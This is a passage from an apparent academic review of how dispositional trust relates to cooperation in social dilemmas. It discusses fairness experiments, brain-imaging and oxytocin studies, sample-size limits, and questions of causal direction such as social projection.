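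Perceived fairness could matter when the game has several rounds or somebody in charge. In a theoretical article, *Trust and fear of exploitation in a public goods dilemma*, De Cremer (1999) proposed that trust makes people less afraid of exploitation, and also related trust to perceptions of fairness. Later experiments support a further link, from fair procedures to cooperation. In *Cooperation with leaders in social dilemmas*, De Cremer and van Knippenberg (2003) varied how accurate a procedure was in one study and whether participants had a voice in another. Both affected contributions to a public good, but only among people who received less than an equal share. De Cremer and Tyler, with other colleagues, found in a scenario experiment and a survey that fair procedures lead people to cooperate by making them identify more closely with the authority, a process they call self–other merging.

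Trust may affect contributions through perceived fairness. Trust correlates with perceived fairness at .28. If perceived fairness correlated with contributions at .30, an invented figure, this route would produce a correlation of about .08 between trust and contributions. That would be about half of the .15 in the largest meta-analysis, but only in situations where people have been treated in a way they can judge as fair or unfair.

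De Cremer and Stouten's 2003 experiment on when people find cooperation justified examined both trust and self–other merging. Participants contributed most when they both trusted the other members and felt close to them. Balliet and Van Lange list a correlation of .45 between trust and cooperation among its 76 participants, well above their average of .26, possibly because the trust measure also covered whether participants thought others saw them as trustworthy. The result fits goal/expectation theory, with closeness to the group supplying the goal and trust supplying the expectation. But it does not show that trusting people cooperated because they judged anything to be fairer.

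### When someone breaks the equality rule

Jeroen Stouten's experiments come closer to testing how trusting people judge unfairness within a social dilemma. His doctoral dissertation, *Virtue Summons the Fury* (2005), used public goods games with a threshold. In one version, four players have 20 chips each, and if they contribute at least 40 in total, they share a bonus of 80 chips equally. An obvious way to reach the threshold is for everyone to give 10.

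Nearly everyone did. In a similar scenario with €500 each and a threshold of €1,000, participants chose to give €254 on average, with a standard deviation of only €18. In the game with chips, the average was 10.07. Trust made no significant difference to contributions in any of these experiments. Balliet and Van Lange report correlations between dispositional trust and contributions in four samples from Stouten's research, and their simple average is about .05:

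| Sample | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished data, 2005 | 108 | .20 |
| Article of 2005 | 108 | −.01 |
| Article of 2006, first study | 80 | −.01 |
| Article of 2006, second study | 108 | .01 |

These results provide little evidence on whether trust matters when people have a strong reason to defect. If the other three players give 10 chips each, a player who also gives 10 ends up with 30, keeping 10 and receiving 20 from the bonus. A player who gives nothing ends up with 20. Contributing an equal share is therefore more profitable for anyone who expects the others to do the same, as in an assurance game. And when almost everyone contributes the same amount, there is little variation for any trait to predict.

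Stouten studied how people react when somebody breaks the equality rule. Stouten, de Cremer and van Dijk (2006) later published the three experiments on trust in *Violating Equality in Social Dilemmas*. In the first, participants answered Yamagishi's trust questions and then read that two group members had given €250 but a third had given only €100, so the group missed the threshold. The third member explained either that they had expected the others to give enough or that their state subsidy had not yet arrived. The second experiment used real groups and chips. Stouten raised or lowered participants' trust beforehand by showing them how four other people had chosen in a separate game, and why. The alleged violator gave 2 chips and blamed either their own calculation or a computer fault.

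| Average reaction, from 1 to 7 | Selfish explanation | Outside cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, low trust (irritation) | 5.39 | 5.16 |
| Scenario, high trust (irritation) | 6.00 | 4.25 |
| Chips, low trust (negative emotions) | 3.64 | 4.25 |
| Chips, high trust (negative emotions) | 4.32 | 3.55 |

In the second experiment, high and low trusters reacted almost identically on average across the two explanations (3.94 and 3.95), so trusting people were not more forgiving overall. High trusters' reactions depended on the explanation, while low trusters were about equally annoyed whichever explanation the violator gave. This resembles the 2015 pattern, in which trusting people give the benefit of the doubt but react strongly to a clear breach. It fits less well with the idea that trusting people simply see the same conduct as fairer.

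Another result from the first experiment counts against that idea. High and low trusters differed in how irritated they felt, but not significantly in how far they thought the explanation excused the violator's behaviour. However, the analysis included only 70 people, split into two groups by trust score, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one in the hiring vignettes.

The third experiment made everyone trusting and told some participants that the violator had lied. Participants who had heard about the computer fault fined the violator 28 points on average if they learned that it was a lie, and 10 points if they learned that it was true. Trusting people's leniency therefore seems to depend on believing the excuse. The experiment had no low-trust group, though, so it cannot show whether distrustful people would have reacted differently.

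These reactions also depend on people's values. In an earlier experiment from the dissertation, a member again broke the equality rule, but a computer draw sometimes awarded the group its bonus anyway. Proselfs reported more positive emotions when the group received the bonus than when it did not (means of 3.61 and 2.75), while prosocials' feelings did not differ significantly between the two cases. Stouten concludes that prosocials care about equality as a matter of fairness, while proselfs care about it because it helps the group get paid. A study that links trust to perceived unfairness therefore also needs to measure social value orientation.

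### Measuring trust, fairness and cooperation together

Breaking the equality rule can also affect later contributions. Stouten, De Cremer and van Dijk (2009), in *Behavioral (In)tolerance of equality in social dilemmas*, found that people kept giving an equal share when they faced the whole group again. When they faced only the violator, people gave less, especially low trusters.

The result can be explained without a fairness judgement, however. Low trusters may have taken the violation as evidence about their partner and given less because they expected the partner to repeat it, which would be the expectation route. High trusters could consider the violation equally unfair and still think it unlikely to happen again.

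The studies that come closest to measuring general trust, judgements of fairness and cooperation together each lack a suitable measure of one of them. De Cremer and Tyler, and Van Dijke and Verboon, combined trust, procedural fairness and cooperation or compliance, but the trust was in authorities, not in people in general. Thöni and colleagues' Danish experiment combined general trust, a belief about how fair people are and contributions to a public good, but its fairness question concerned strangers in general, not how the other players had behaved.

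A direct test would measure general trust and social value orientation some weeks before a repeated public goods game. In the game, every participant would see programmed partners make the same ambiguous low contribution, then rate how fair it was, state what they expected next and choose their own next contribution. If distrustful people rated the low contribution as less fair, and those ratings predicted their next contribution even after controlling for expectations, that would be good evidence that trust affects cooperation partly through judgements of fairness.

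## What brain imaging shows about trust and cooperation

Psychologists usually have to infer expectations, fear of exploitation and judgements of fairness from questionnaires and choices. Brain imaging offers another kind of evidence. If trusting people cooperate because they think differently about their partners, the difference might be visible in the brain regions people use to think about others. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* treats imaging research as evidence that dispositional trust plays a role in decisions to cooperate. The most directly relevant study found a more complicated pattern, in which trust went with more cooperation in one group of people but had its larger effect on brain activity in another.

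### What a scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects it because oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood. The scanner records a signal every second or two from each of many small cubes of the brain, called voxels, which are typically 2 to 4 millimetres wide. The signal is slow and indirect. Each voxel contains a very large number of nerve cells, and researchers cannot tell from the signal what those cells are doing.

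Every part of the brain is always somewhat active, so the signal during a game means little on its own. Researchers compare it with the signal during another task and call the difference a contrast. Suppose a region's signal is 1.2% above its resting level while people play a prisoner's dilemma, and 0.9% above it while they play a coordination game, in which the players' interests agree. The contrast is 0.3 percentage points. The subtraction removes the signal from whatever the two tasks share, such as reading a payoff table and pressing a button. But only the prisoner's dilemma tempts people to exploit their partner, and it may also take more thought. Either difference could produce the 0.3 points.

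To study a trait such as trust, researchers also test whether the contrast is larger in one group of people than in another, or whether it increases with people's questionnaire scores.

### Trust and the prisoner's dilemma in the scanner

In *Establishing cooperation in a mixed motive social dilemma* (2014), Emonds and colleagues scanned people while they played a series of one-shot, anonymous prisoner's dilemmas and, for comparison, a coordination game without any conflict of interest. The researchers had sorted the participants into prosocials and proselfs and measured their dispositional trust. Their analysis controlled for age, gender and whether the participant had cooperated in the previous round.

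More trusting participants cooperated more if they were prosocials, but not if they were proselfs. Boone and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with signals of trust.

In the scans, prosocials showed more activity than proselfs in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the temporo-parietal junction (above and behind the ear), and the precuneus (on the inner surface towards the back of the brain). Researchers often call these social cognition regions because they tend to be active when people think about what others think or want. But trust had a larger marginal effect on activity in three such regions among proselfs than among prosocials.

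| | Prosocials | Proselfs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in social cognition regions | Higher | Lower |
| Effect of trust on that activity | Smaller | Larger |
| Effect of trust on cooperation | More cooperation | No increase |

The marginal effect of trust here is the change in brain activity associated with one more point of trust, other things being equal. As an invented example, suppose one more point of trust goes with 0.05 more units of activity among prosocials and 0.20 among proselfs, and raises the chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points among prosocials but not at all among proselfs. The marginal effect on brain activity would then be four times as large among proselfs, even though trust doesn't change their chance of cooperating.

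One explanation, from goal/expectation theory, is that a trusting proself may think more about the partner than a distrustful proself does, but still lack the goal of cooperating. Another is that prosocials may think hard about their partners whatever their level of trust, so trust makes less difference to how much they do so. The scans cannot distinguish between these explanations because both imply the same pattern of brain activity.

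The link between trust and cooperation among prosocials comes from the choices they made, and the researchers could have found it without a scanner. It therefore goes too far to say that imaging shows trust promoting cooperation. The scans count against the idea that trust leads to cooperation just by increasing activity in these regions. If it did, the proselfs should have become more cooperative too.

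Emonds and colleagues also ran an event-related analysis, which measures brain activity around individual decisions instead of averaging it over a whole task. When prosocials cooperated, they showed significantly more activity in the precuneus than proselfs did. The researchers suggest that prosocials are more inclined to work out what others intend, and that they want their choice to match a shared norm. Because the analysis compared prosocials with proselfs, the result is more about people's values than their trust.

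### Learning to cooperate with a group

A dispositionally trusting person starts out expecting cooperation, but people can also learn to expect it. *Trust as commodity* (2017), by Lambert and colleagues, compared how 19 proselfs and 19 prosocials learned this. Each participant played 120 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the players move one after the other, in the scanner. The partners were anonymous members of a fixed group who kept returning in random order and cooperated 60% of the time. Participants could therefore learn how cooperative the group was, but not how cooperative any one partner was.

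Cooperation rose over the 120 games, faster among proselfs than prosocials. Proselfs also showed more activity in the precuneus and in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain that is often active when people learn from rewards. The researchers conclude that proselfs rely more than prosocials on trial and error to decide whether cooperating is worthwhile.

A proself could have good financial reasons to learn this way. Suppose that the payoffs are the usual $4, $3, $2 and $1, that the participant moves first, and that partners answer cooperation with cooperation 60% of the time and always answer defection with defection. Cooperating then earns 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $1 = $2.20 on average, and defecting earns $2. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate once they have learned that partners reciprocate more than half the time. These assumptions are only an illustration, but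 they show how proselfs could cooperate more without having come to care about mutual cooperation.

Participants learned a state expectation about one group, so the study does not test whether a general view of people affects cooperation. The study is also small. With 19 people in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. This calculation assumes a single comparison, but an imaging study makes many.

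### What an active region can reveal

Both experiments found differences in precuneus activity, but the researchers interpreted them differently. Emonds and colleagues found more activity there among cooperating prosocials and took it as a sign that they were inferring other people's intentions. Lambert and colleagues found more activity there among proselfs and took it as a sign that they were relating events to themselves (self-referencing). Both interpretations could be right, since the games were different and the precuneus probably does more than one thing. But the researchers based these interpretations on earlier studies, and the scans themselves don't favour either one.

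Neuroscientists call this reverse inference: reasoning backwards from an active region to the mental process that must have caused the activity. How safe it is depends on how selective the region is. By Bayes' rule:

probability of the process, given activity = *ab* / (*ab* + *c*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* is how often the region is active when the process occurs, *c* is how often it is active otherwise, and *b* is how likely the process seemed before the scan. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve thinking about other minds and in 30% of other tasks. If the probability that people were thinking about other minds was 50% before the scan, activity in the region raises it to 67%. If the region were active in 50% of other tasks, the probability would rise only to 55%.

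Activity in the temporo-parietal junction is hard to interpret. In an earlier study, Emonds and colleagues had interpreted it as mentalising, which means working out what someone else believes or wants, but in 2014 they qualified this interpretation. Patients with damage to the region had trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs, but also with a similarly demanding task about photographs. Other researchers found the region active when people read about the thoughts and feelings of characters in a story. It may therefore process the meaning of words about mental states as much as it supports reasoning about minds.

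Asking participants after each choice what they expected the partner to do, and why, would help test this interpretation. If precuneus activity varied with those expectations, the interpretation would rest on participants' reports and not only on the functions usually attributed to the region.

### Differences in brain structure

Other studies examine brain structure rather than what people do in the scanner. Structural scans measure the amount of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the nerve cell bodies. Because brain structure changes slowly, it seems well suited to studying a lasting trait.

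Brian Haas and students at the University of Georgia compared people's brain structure with their tendency to trust others. More trusting people had more grey matter in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps evaluate social rewards, according to the university's *Study finds brain structure varies depending on trust level*. The amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things, was larger in both the most and the least trusting people.

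A later study, *The neuroanatomy of social trust predicts depression vulnerability* (2022), found a different pattern when it checked several regions that earlier work had tied to social thinking. People with higher trust scores had more grey matter in the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lie higher in the frontal lobe, and in the precuneus and the neighbouring posterior cingulate cortex. The study also checked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, but neither correlated significantly with trust. The significant correlations ranged from .11 to .18, so trust and the volume of any one region shared 1 to 3% of their variation.

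The Dallas Heart Study had a much larger sample but measured trust in neighbours. In Dolan's 2019 report, *Brain imaging study uncovers new details*, Mohona Sadhu and colleagues describe the results for 1,527 people. More trusting people had a larger left amygdala, a smaller left caudate and a thinner patch of the right anterior cingulate cortex. These results are hard to compare with those of the other studies because trust in neighbours may come from years of dealings with particular people, and because participants answered the trust question and had their scans almost seven years apart on average.

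The three studies agree on very little. They used different measures of trust and examined different brain regions, so their disagreement does not refute any of them. But it makes it hard to name a part of the brain that is reliably larger in trusting people.

### Predicting trust from a scan

Predicting how trusting someone is with a model built from other people's data is a stricter test than finding a correlation among people already studied. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tried this with 89 students in Beijing in *Prediction of trust propensity from intrinsic brain morphology and functional connectome*. Each student had nine units of money to send or keep in a one-shot trust game, and they sent four on average.

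The researchers set one student aside, found the voxels where grey matter volume correlated with the amount sent among the other 88, and used those voxels to build a formula to predict what the remaining student had sent. They repeated this for every student. Without this check, a model based on more than 180,000 voxels could fit all 89 students perfectly by chance and still fail to predict what anyone else would send.

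They also tried to predict sending from resting connectivity, which is how closely signals from different brain regions rise and fall together while a person lies still. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome-based prediction of trust propensity in older adults*, used it to predict sending in 101 people in Shenzhen whose average age was 64. In the table, the mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and actual amounts. The last column gives the error from predicting the group average for everybody, without brain data. For the students, this figure follows from the standard error that Feng and colleagues report.

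| Prediction | People | Correlation with actual sending | Mean squared error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, grey matter | 89 | .33 | 2.06 | about 2.3 |
| Students, connectivity | 89 | .39 | 2.89 | about 2.3 |
| Older adults, connectivity, leaving out one person at a time | 101 | .38 | 1.02 | about 1 |
| Older adults, connectivity, leaving out a tenth at a time | 101 | .25 | 1.06 | about 1 |

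All four correlations are better than chance, but only the grey matter model predicts the actual amounts more accurately than guessing the average, and only by about a tenth. This is possible because a model can rank people roughly correctly and still miss the amounts badly. The students' connectivity model is also weaker because it used only the voxels that had already worked for grey matter in the same 89 people. Connectivity across the whole brain did not reliably predict sending.

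Feng and colleagues also tested a second sample of 86 students, who had to send all their money or none of it. Of these, 35 sent it and 51 kept it. The model classified 62 of the 86 (72%) correctly, compared with the 51 (59%) it would have got right by predicting that everyone would keep the money. This is better evidence that the pattern extends to new people, though the researchers reused only the choice of voxels from the first sample and retrained the formula on the second.

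Some studies in this literature also share participants. The 89 students were also in the sample for Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), *Connectome-based model predicts individual differences in propensity to trust*, so that paper and the later one are not independent evidence.

The studies differ on which parts of the brain matter. Feng and colleagues report that Bellucci, Hahn and colleagues, in *Functional connectivity of specific resting-state networks predicts trust and reciprocity*, could predict trust only from the default mode network, a set of regions that is often active when people think about themselves or others. Feng and colleagues found that this network contributed, as did a network for self-control and regions for movement and vision. In the older adults, the default mode network and a network that responds to threats and other important events both mattered.

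Chen and colleagues think that older people rely more on social intuition and less on calculation. They may be right, but such results can depend on which brain networks the model includes. They tested each network by removing it, and removing the one for movement and touch raised the correlation from .38 to .47, although no theory of trust implies that the model should do better without it.

Reverse inference is a problem here too. Feng and colleagues looked up their regions in a database of more than 11,000 fMRI studies and found that the movement and vision group was most strongly associated with action, gaze and motor tasks. They argue that these regions help people calculate how much money to send, because children learn numbers by counting on their fingers, and counting and finger movement continue to share parts of the brain. They also assign part of the precuneus to this cost-benefit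 calculation, which gives it a third role besides reading intentions and self-referencing. Some research supports the finger-counting argument, but the students were not calculating anything during their scans.

These models predict how much people send in a trust game, which the researchers call trust propensity. Naef and Schupp found that such behaviour correlated at only .12 with answers to questions about trust. Generosity may account for some of what people send, since among the older adults sending correlated at .28 with how much they gave away in a dictator game. When Feng and colleagues controlled for dictator giving, their grey matter correlation fell only from .33 to .30, so it probably reflects more than generosity. This does not show that it reflects a general expectation about strangers, which a model trained on questionnaire answers would test more directly.

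### How many people a study needs

Much of the instability in these results may come from small samples. The table below shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of a given size. The middle column is for a single test at the usual significance threshold. The last column is for 100 regions tested at once, with a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%.

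| True correlation | People needed, one test | People needed, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 85 | 200 |
| .15 | 350 | 820 |
| .10 | 780 | 1,900 |
| .05 | 3,100 | 7,500 |

If the links between trust and individual brain regions are about as strong as the .11 to .18 in the 2022 study, a sample of 100 people will usually be too small to detect them, and any that are detected will be overestimated. With 89 people, only correlations above .21 are statistically significant, so a true correlation of .10 can reach significance only if chance at least doubles it in the sample.

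Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Such studies search the whole brain for links with a trait, as the studies of trust do. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) gives the same warning for personality research and adds that fMRI measures have poor test-retest reliability, so the same person's scan can look different on another day. The attenuation formula therefore applies to the scans as well as the trust questionnaires.

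In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023), Spisak, Bingel and Wager argue that studies can need far fewer than thousands of people if they use multivariate models, which combine information from many regions into a single prediction. They say this avoids many of the problems with testing one voxel at a time. The models of trust by Feng and Chen and their colleagues are multivariate, so they may be less fragile than the correlations with single regions, but their mean squared errors suggest that they still predict poorly.

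Two imaging studies of social value orientation differ greatly in sample size. Hahn, Notebaert and colleagues (2015), in *Reliance on functional resting-state network for stable task control predicts behavioral tendency*, used a model of five minutes of resting brain activity to tell 15 prosocials from 14 individualists with 75% accuracy. With only 29 people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%. Fariña, Rojek-Giffin and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex*, measured the thickness of 74 cortical areas in each hemisphere in 194 people. More prosocial people had a thicker cortex in one of these areas, a groove on the underside of the left frontal lobe.

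The researchers found no link in the temporal and parietal areas that earlier research had connected with empathy and perspective-taking. This does not contradict Emonds and colleagues, since people can use a region more without it being thicker. The one positive result is uncertain because the researchers corrected for the number of areas within each lobe, but not for testing four lobes in each of two hemispheres. With eight sets of tests, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result even if none of the links were real.

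Small samples are less of a problem when researchers compare conditions within the same person. In *Objective Risk in Trust Decisions Under Varying Social Distance* (2026), an exploratory study, 23 people trusted a partner 70% of the time when the objective risk was low and 29% when it was high, a difference large enough to detect easily with 23 people. The editorial *An emerging field with bright prospects* (2023) notes that imaging studies of individual differences do not always need very large samples either. By this reasoning, a finding that people use certain regions more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a coordination game is fairly secure, but far more data are needed to show that trust changes the size of that difference, and does so more in proselfs than in prosocials.

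### Oxytocin as a way to raise trust

Imaging studies compare people who already differ in trust, whereas a drug that raised trust would let researchers change it directly. The leading candidate has been oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding that also affects social bonding in several mammals. According to *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, Kosfeld and colleagues had people play a trust game in 2005, and those given oxytocin as a nasal spray sent more money than those who did not receive it.

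Later studies often failed to find an effect of oxytocin on trust. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022), a 2015 review counted six failed replications and concluded that the evidence did not reliably connect the hormone with trust. An early study had also found a very large effect in the envelope task, where participants write down confidential information and how open they leave the envelope is used to measure their trust in the experimenter. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to reproduce this effect and could not. Their results rule out a large effect, but not a small one.

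One defence of the original finding was that the replications had left out the brief contact players had with one another before the game in 2005. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) therefore ran the game both with and without this contact. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 study, published its plan in advance and recruited enough people for a more than 95% chance of detecting the effect. With contact, oxytocin had no effect on trust, and the team wrote that the general hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed".

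They did notice one possible exception. Among people with a low disposition to trust, oxytocin may have raised sending when there had been no contact. The researchers found this only by looking through the data afterwards, and such patterns often turn out to be chance. Two groups have since followed it up, and they disagree:

| | Kroll and colleagues | Vogt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New participants | 211 | 359 low-trusting men |
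| Earlier data added | 321 people from the 2020 study | 219 low-trusting people |
| Effect of oxytocin on sending | None found | About 15% more (16.9% with the earlier data) |
| Effect depends on dispositional trust? | No evidence that it does | Not within the low-trusting group |

In *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*, Kroll and colleagues repeated the 2005 experiment with people of all levels of trust. In the combined data, any effect was too small for most researchers to care about. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to recruit only men who scored low on trust, and kept the players completely anonymous.

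The two results could both be right. The older adults in Chen and colleagues' study sent 4.08 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.41, so a 15% increase would be about 0.6 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Kroll and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small if it existed only among the less trusting of their 211 participants. The difference in anonymity may also matter, since the 2020 hint of an effect came only from the condition without contact.

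The positive result also calls for caution. Vogt and colleagues recruited no trusting men, so their experiment alone cannot show that the effect is limited to distrustful men. That conclusion depends on comparing their result with studies that found no general effect. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2020 study where the idea originated. They registered their plan before testing it, but no independent group has yet found the same effect.

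It is also unclear how oxytocin would increase trust. In a University of Zurich press release, Fehr suggests that it may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate or reduce the fear of being cheated. The threshold model of cooperation includes both factors. Asking senders how much they expect back would help separate the two. If oxytocin increased the amount sent but not the expected return, reduced fear of betrayal would be the better explanation.

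Neither possibility requires a lasting change in how people see strangers, so a man who sends more money after one dose of oxytocin may be as distrustful as before when he next fills out a questionnaire. These experiments also used the trust game, so they do not show whether oxytocin would raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

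## Whether trust causes cooperation

Cooperation correlates at about .15 with dispositional trust and about .58 with state expectations, but these correlations do not show what causes what. Trust may make people cooperate, as goal/expectation theory holds. But people who are inclined to cooperate may come to expect it from others, or something else, such as concern for others' welfare, may make people both trusting and cooperative.

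Researchers can tell these explanations apart where they predict different results. Most tests concern state expectations, because an experimenter can change what someone expects from a partner within minutes but cannot easily change how that person sees people in general.

### Judging others by oneself

People who know nothing about a partner may guess that the partner would act as they would, which psychologists call social projection. When projection leads people to overestimate how many others share their choices, psychologists call the result the false consensus effect. If projection explains the correlation between trust and cooperation, people trust others because they are inclined to cooperate themselves.

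It is reasonable to project your own choice onto others to some extent. Suppose you have no idea how many people cooperate, and think every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Your own choice is then a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, if you cooperate, your estimate should be that two thirds of people cooperate, and if you defect, one third. Cooperators' and defectors' estimates would therefore differ by 33 percentage points even if expectations had no influence on anyone's choice.

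Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, tested whether people's choices influence their expectations of others. Participants made a single choice in groups of eight. Each received $2.50 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected, and the incentive to defect was $8. Those who cooperated expected much more cooperation than those who defected. In a further experiment, observers who had no choice to make also predicted what the players would do, and their predictions varied less than the players' did. If the only link were that expectations shaped choices, having to choose should not have made predictions more varied, so the players' own decisions probably affected what they expected.

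Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, adds that defectors predicted the overall rate of cooperation more accurately than cooperators did, but were no better at predicting which individuals would cooperate. Similarly, someone who calls heads on every coin toss is correct as often as someone who calls heads half the time, although only the second person predicts the correct proportion of heads. Defectors may therefore have had no special insight, since only about 30% of people cooperated in the groups that could not discuss the problem, and a defector who assumed that others were similar would have been roughly right about the rate.

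Projection could also cause cooperation, which is the theory in *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation*. A player might reason that others facing the same decision will probably decide the same way. Let *s* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the player. With T, R, P and S as before, cooperating is worth *s*R + (1 − *s*)S and defecting is worth *s*P + (1 − *s*)T. The player should cooperate if:

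*s* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

In the game with payoffs of $4, $3, $2 and $1, this means that *s* must be above 75%. In the milder version, with payoffs of $4, $3.50, $1.50 and $1, it must be above 60%. Even a selfish player would cooperate if they projected strongly enough, and would do so more readily when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. Gächter and colleagues found the same effect of payoffs in prisoner's dilemmas, which the earlier threshold model could explain only with an added assumption.

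A player's choice has no effect on the partner's, so defecting still earns more, but people may reason as if the two choices were linked. According to *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, though this is also a correlation.

The volunteer's dilemma gives a cleaner test of whether people project their own choices onto others. In this game, one person has to bear a cost so that everyone benefits. People who expect someone else to volunteer should hold back, so expectations and volunteering should be negatively correlated if expectations guide choices, whereas projection should make the correlation positive. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) found a positive correlation. Projection can therefore be strong enough to hide the effect that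 expectations should have on choices.

Dispositional trust could come from the same process. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2010) argue in *The Right Amount of Trust* that people judge how trustworthy others are by extrapolating from their own trustworthiness. A trust questionnaire would then partly measure the respondent's own trustworthiness, which would help explain why the survey index at Harvard predicted who returned money better than it predicted who sent it.

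This does not rule out an effect of trust on behaviour. Butler and colleagues suggest that highly trustworthy people become too optimistic, take too many risks with others and get cheated more often. If so, their beliefs come from their own character but still affect how they behave.

### Expectations as excuses

Someone who has just kept all their money has a motive to say that the others probably did too, because that makes the choice look prudent instead of greedy. An expectation formed this way could not have caused the choice.

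If excuses produced the correlation, it should be weaker when researchers ask about expectations before the choice, because participants have nothing to excuse yet. Pletzer and colleagues cite Balliet and Van Lange's comparison of 104 studies, in which the correlation was the same whether researchers asked before or after the choice.

This is decent evidence against justification as the main explanation, but people who state an expectation first may have already made up their minds privately, or may feel obliged to choose consistently with what they said. Paying people for accurate guesses helps a little, because they then lose money if they misstate a guess to excuse their choice. Justification is also a less likely explanation for answers to questionnaires that people fill in weeks before a game, as the Harvard students did, because they have no decision to defend yet.

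### Motives behind both

Prosocials might expect more cooperation and also cooperate more. Pletzer and colleagues tested this by combining 33 studies with a total of 4,793 people. Prosocials expected more cooperation than proselfs by 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.3 after adding studies estimated to be missing. Expectations did not differ between proselfs who wanted to earn as much as possible and those who wanted to earn more than the other player.

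They then asked whether expectations mediate the effect of values on cooperation. Social value orientation correlated at .21 with expectations and .32 with cooperation, and expectations correlated at .63 with cooperation. From these correlations, they estimated that .12 of the .32, a little over a third, runs through expectations and that the other .20 is a direct link between values and cooperation.

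The calculation assumes an order of events, however. The same three correlations can also fit a story in which values affect choices and people then infer what others will do from what they themselves did:

| Assumed order | Correlation to explain | Through the middle step | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values → expectations → cooperation | .32 | .12 | .20 |
| Values → cooperation → expectations | .21 | .20 | .01 |

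When the order is reversed, cooperation accounts for almost all of the link between values and expectations, so the mediation result is weak evidence for either order. Pletzer and colleagues acknowledge that the variables could be reordered without affecting how well the model fits. They prefer their own order because experiments that raise expectations also raise cooperation, and because the timing of the question makes no difference.

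Social value orientation, as a shared cause, can explain only a small part of the link between expectations and cooperation. If it alone produced the link, the two would correlate at .07, the product of its correlations with each (.21 × .32). Their actual correlation is .63, and it falls only slightly, to .60, when value orientation is held constant.

Less is known about dispositional trust. Thielmann and colleagues found that social value orientation correlated at .28 with cooperation in social dilemmas. To account for the whole .15 correlation between trust and cooperation, value orientation would have to correlate with trust at about .54 (.15 / .28). That seems high, given that value orientation correlates at only .21 with expectations about partners in a game. But several motives together could account for the correlation, and honesty-humility also correlates with cooperation. Pletzer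 and colleagues describe the relation between trust and social value orientation as an open question.

Their results on whether expectations matter more for some people than for others also bear on the direction of cause. Expectations predicted cooperation almost as well among proselfs as among prosocials. A selfish player who expects others to cooperate might do the same in a repeated game, where it can bring later gains, but has no reason to in a one-shot game. Yet the correlation between expectations and cooperation among proselfs was .65 in one-shot games and .44 in repeated ones. With only five studies of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, proselfs' expectations may partly reflect their choices, because they assume others will choose as they do or want to justify what they chose.

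### Experience that teaches trust

Trust could also build up over years of dealing with people. Pletzer and colleagues describe the triangle hypothesis, which Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski proposed in 1970. It holds that competitive people provoke competition, so they come to think everyone is competitive, while cooperative people meet both cooperation and exploitation, so they expect others to vary.

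Suppose that half of all people cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, and the other half always defect. Someone who always defects will soon see only defection, while someone who always cooperates will see cooperation half the time. The cooperator would score as more trusting on a questionnaire. Both would be reporting their experience accurately, but their own behaviour would have produced the difference in trust.

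Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) extend this idea across generations in a mathematical model in which parents pass on beliefs about how trustworthy others are that tend to be too cautious. People who expect to be cheated avoid dealing with strangers, so they never find out whether they were wrong, and a society can get stuck at a low level of trust. A temporary increase in the benefits of trusting can then raise trust permanently, because people deal with each other and learn that it is safe. Guiso and colleagues built the model to explain why good historical experiences of cooperation seem to have effects more than 500 years later, and tested its predictions against the World Values Survey and the German Socio-Economic Panel.

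If the model is right, trust leads to cooperation and cooperation also leads to trust. But the evidence is observational, and places with a long history of cooperation may also have better courts or more trade, which could affect both trust and cooperation.

A study that followed the same people over time could test which comes first. Researchers would measure trust and cooperation twice and check whether earlier trust predicts later cooperation once they control for earlier cooperation. Measurement error can make this test misleading. Suppose that cooperativeness is a completely stable trait that causes trust, and that trust has no effect on it. Trust correlates at .15 with behaviour in a game, and two games played a year apart correlate at .50 because a single decision is a noisy measure. The standardised coefficient for earlier trust would be:

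(.15 − .15 × .50) / (1 − .15²) = .08

Even if trust had no effect on cooperation, about half of the original association between them would appear to remain. To avoid this, researchers would need to use several games on each occasion or a model that accounts for measurement error.

### Changing what people expect

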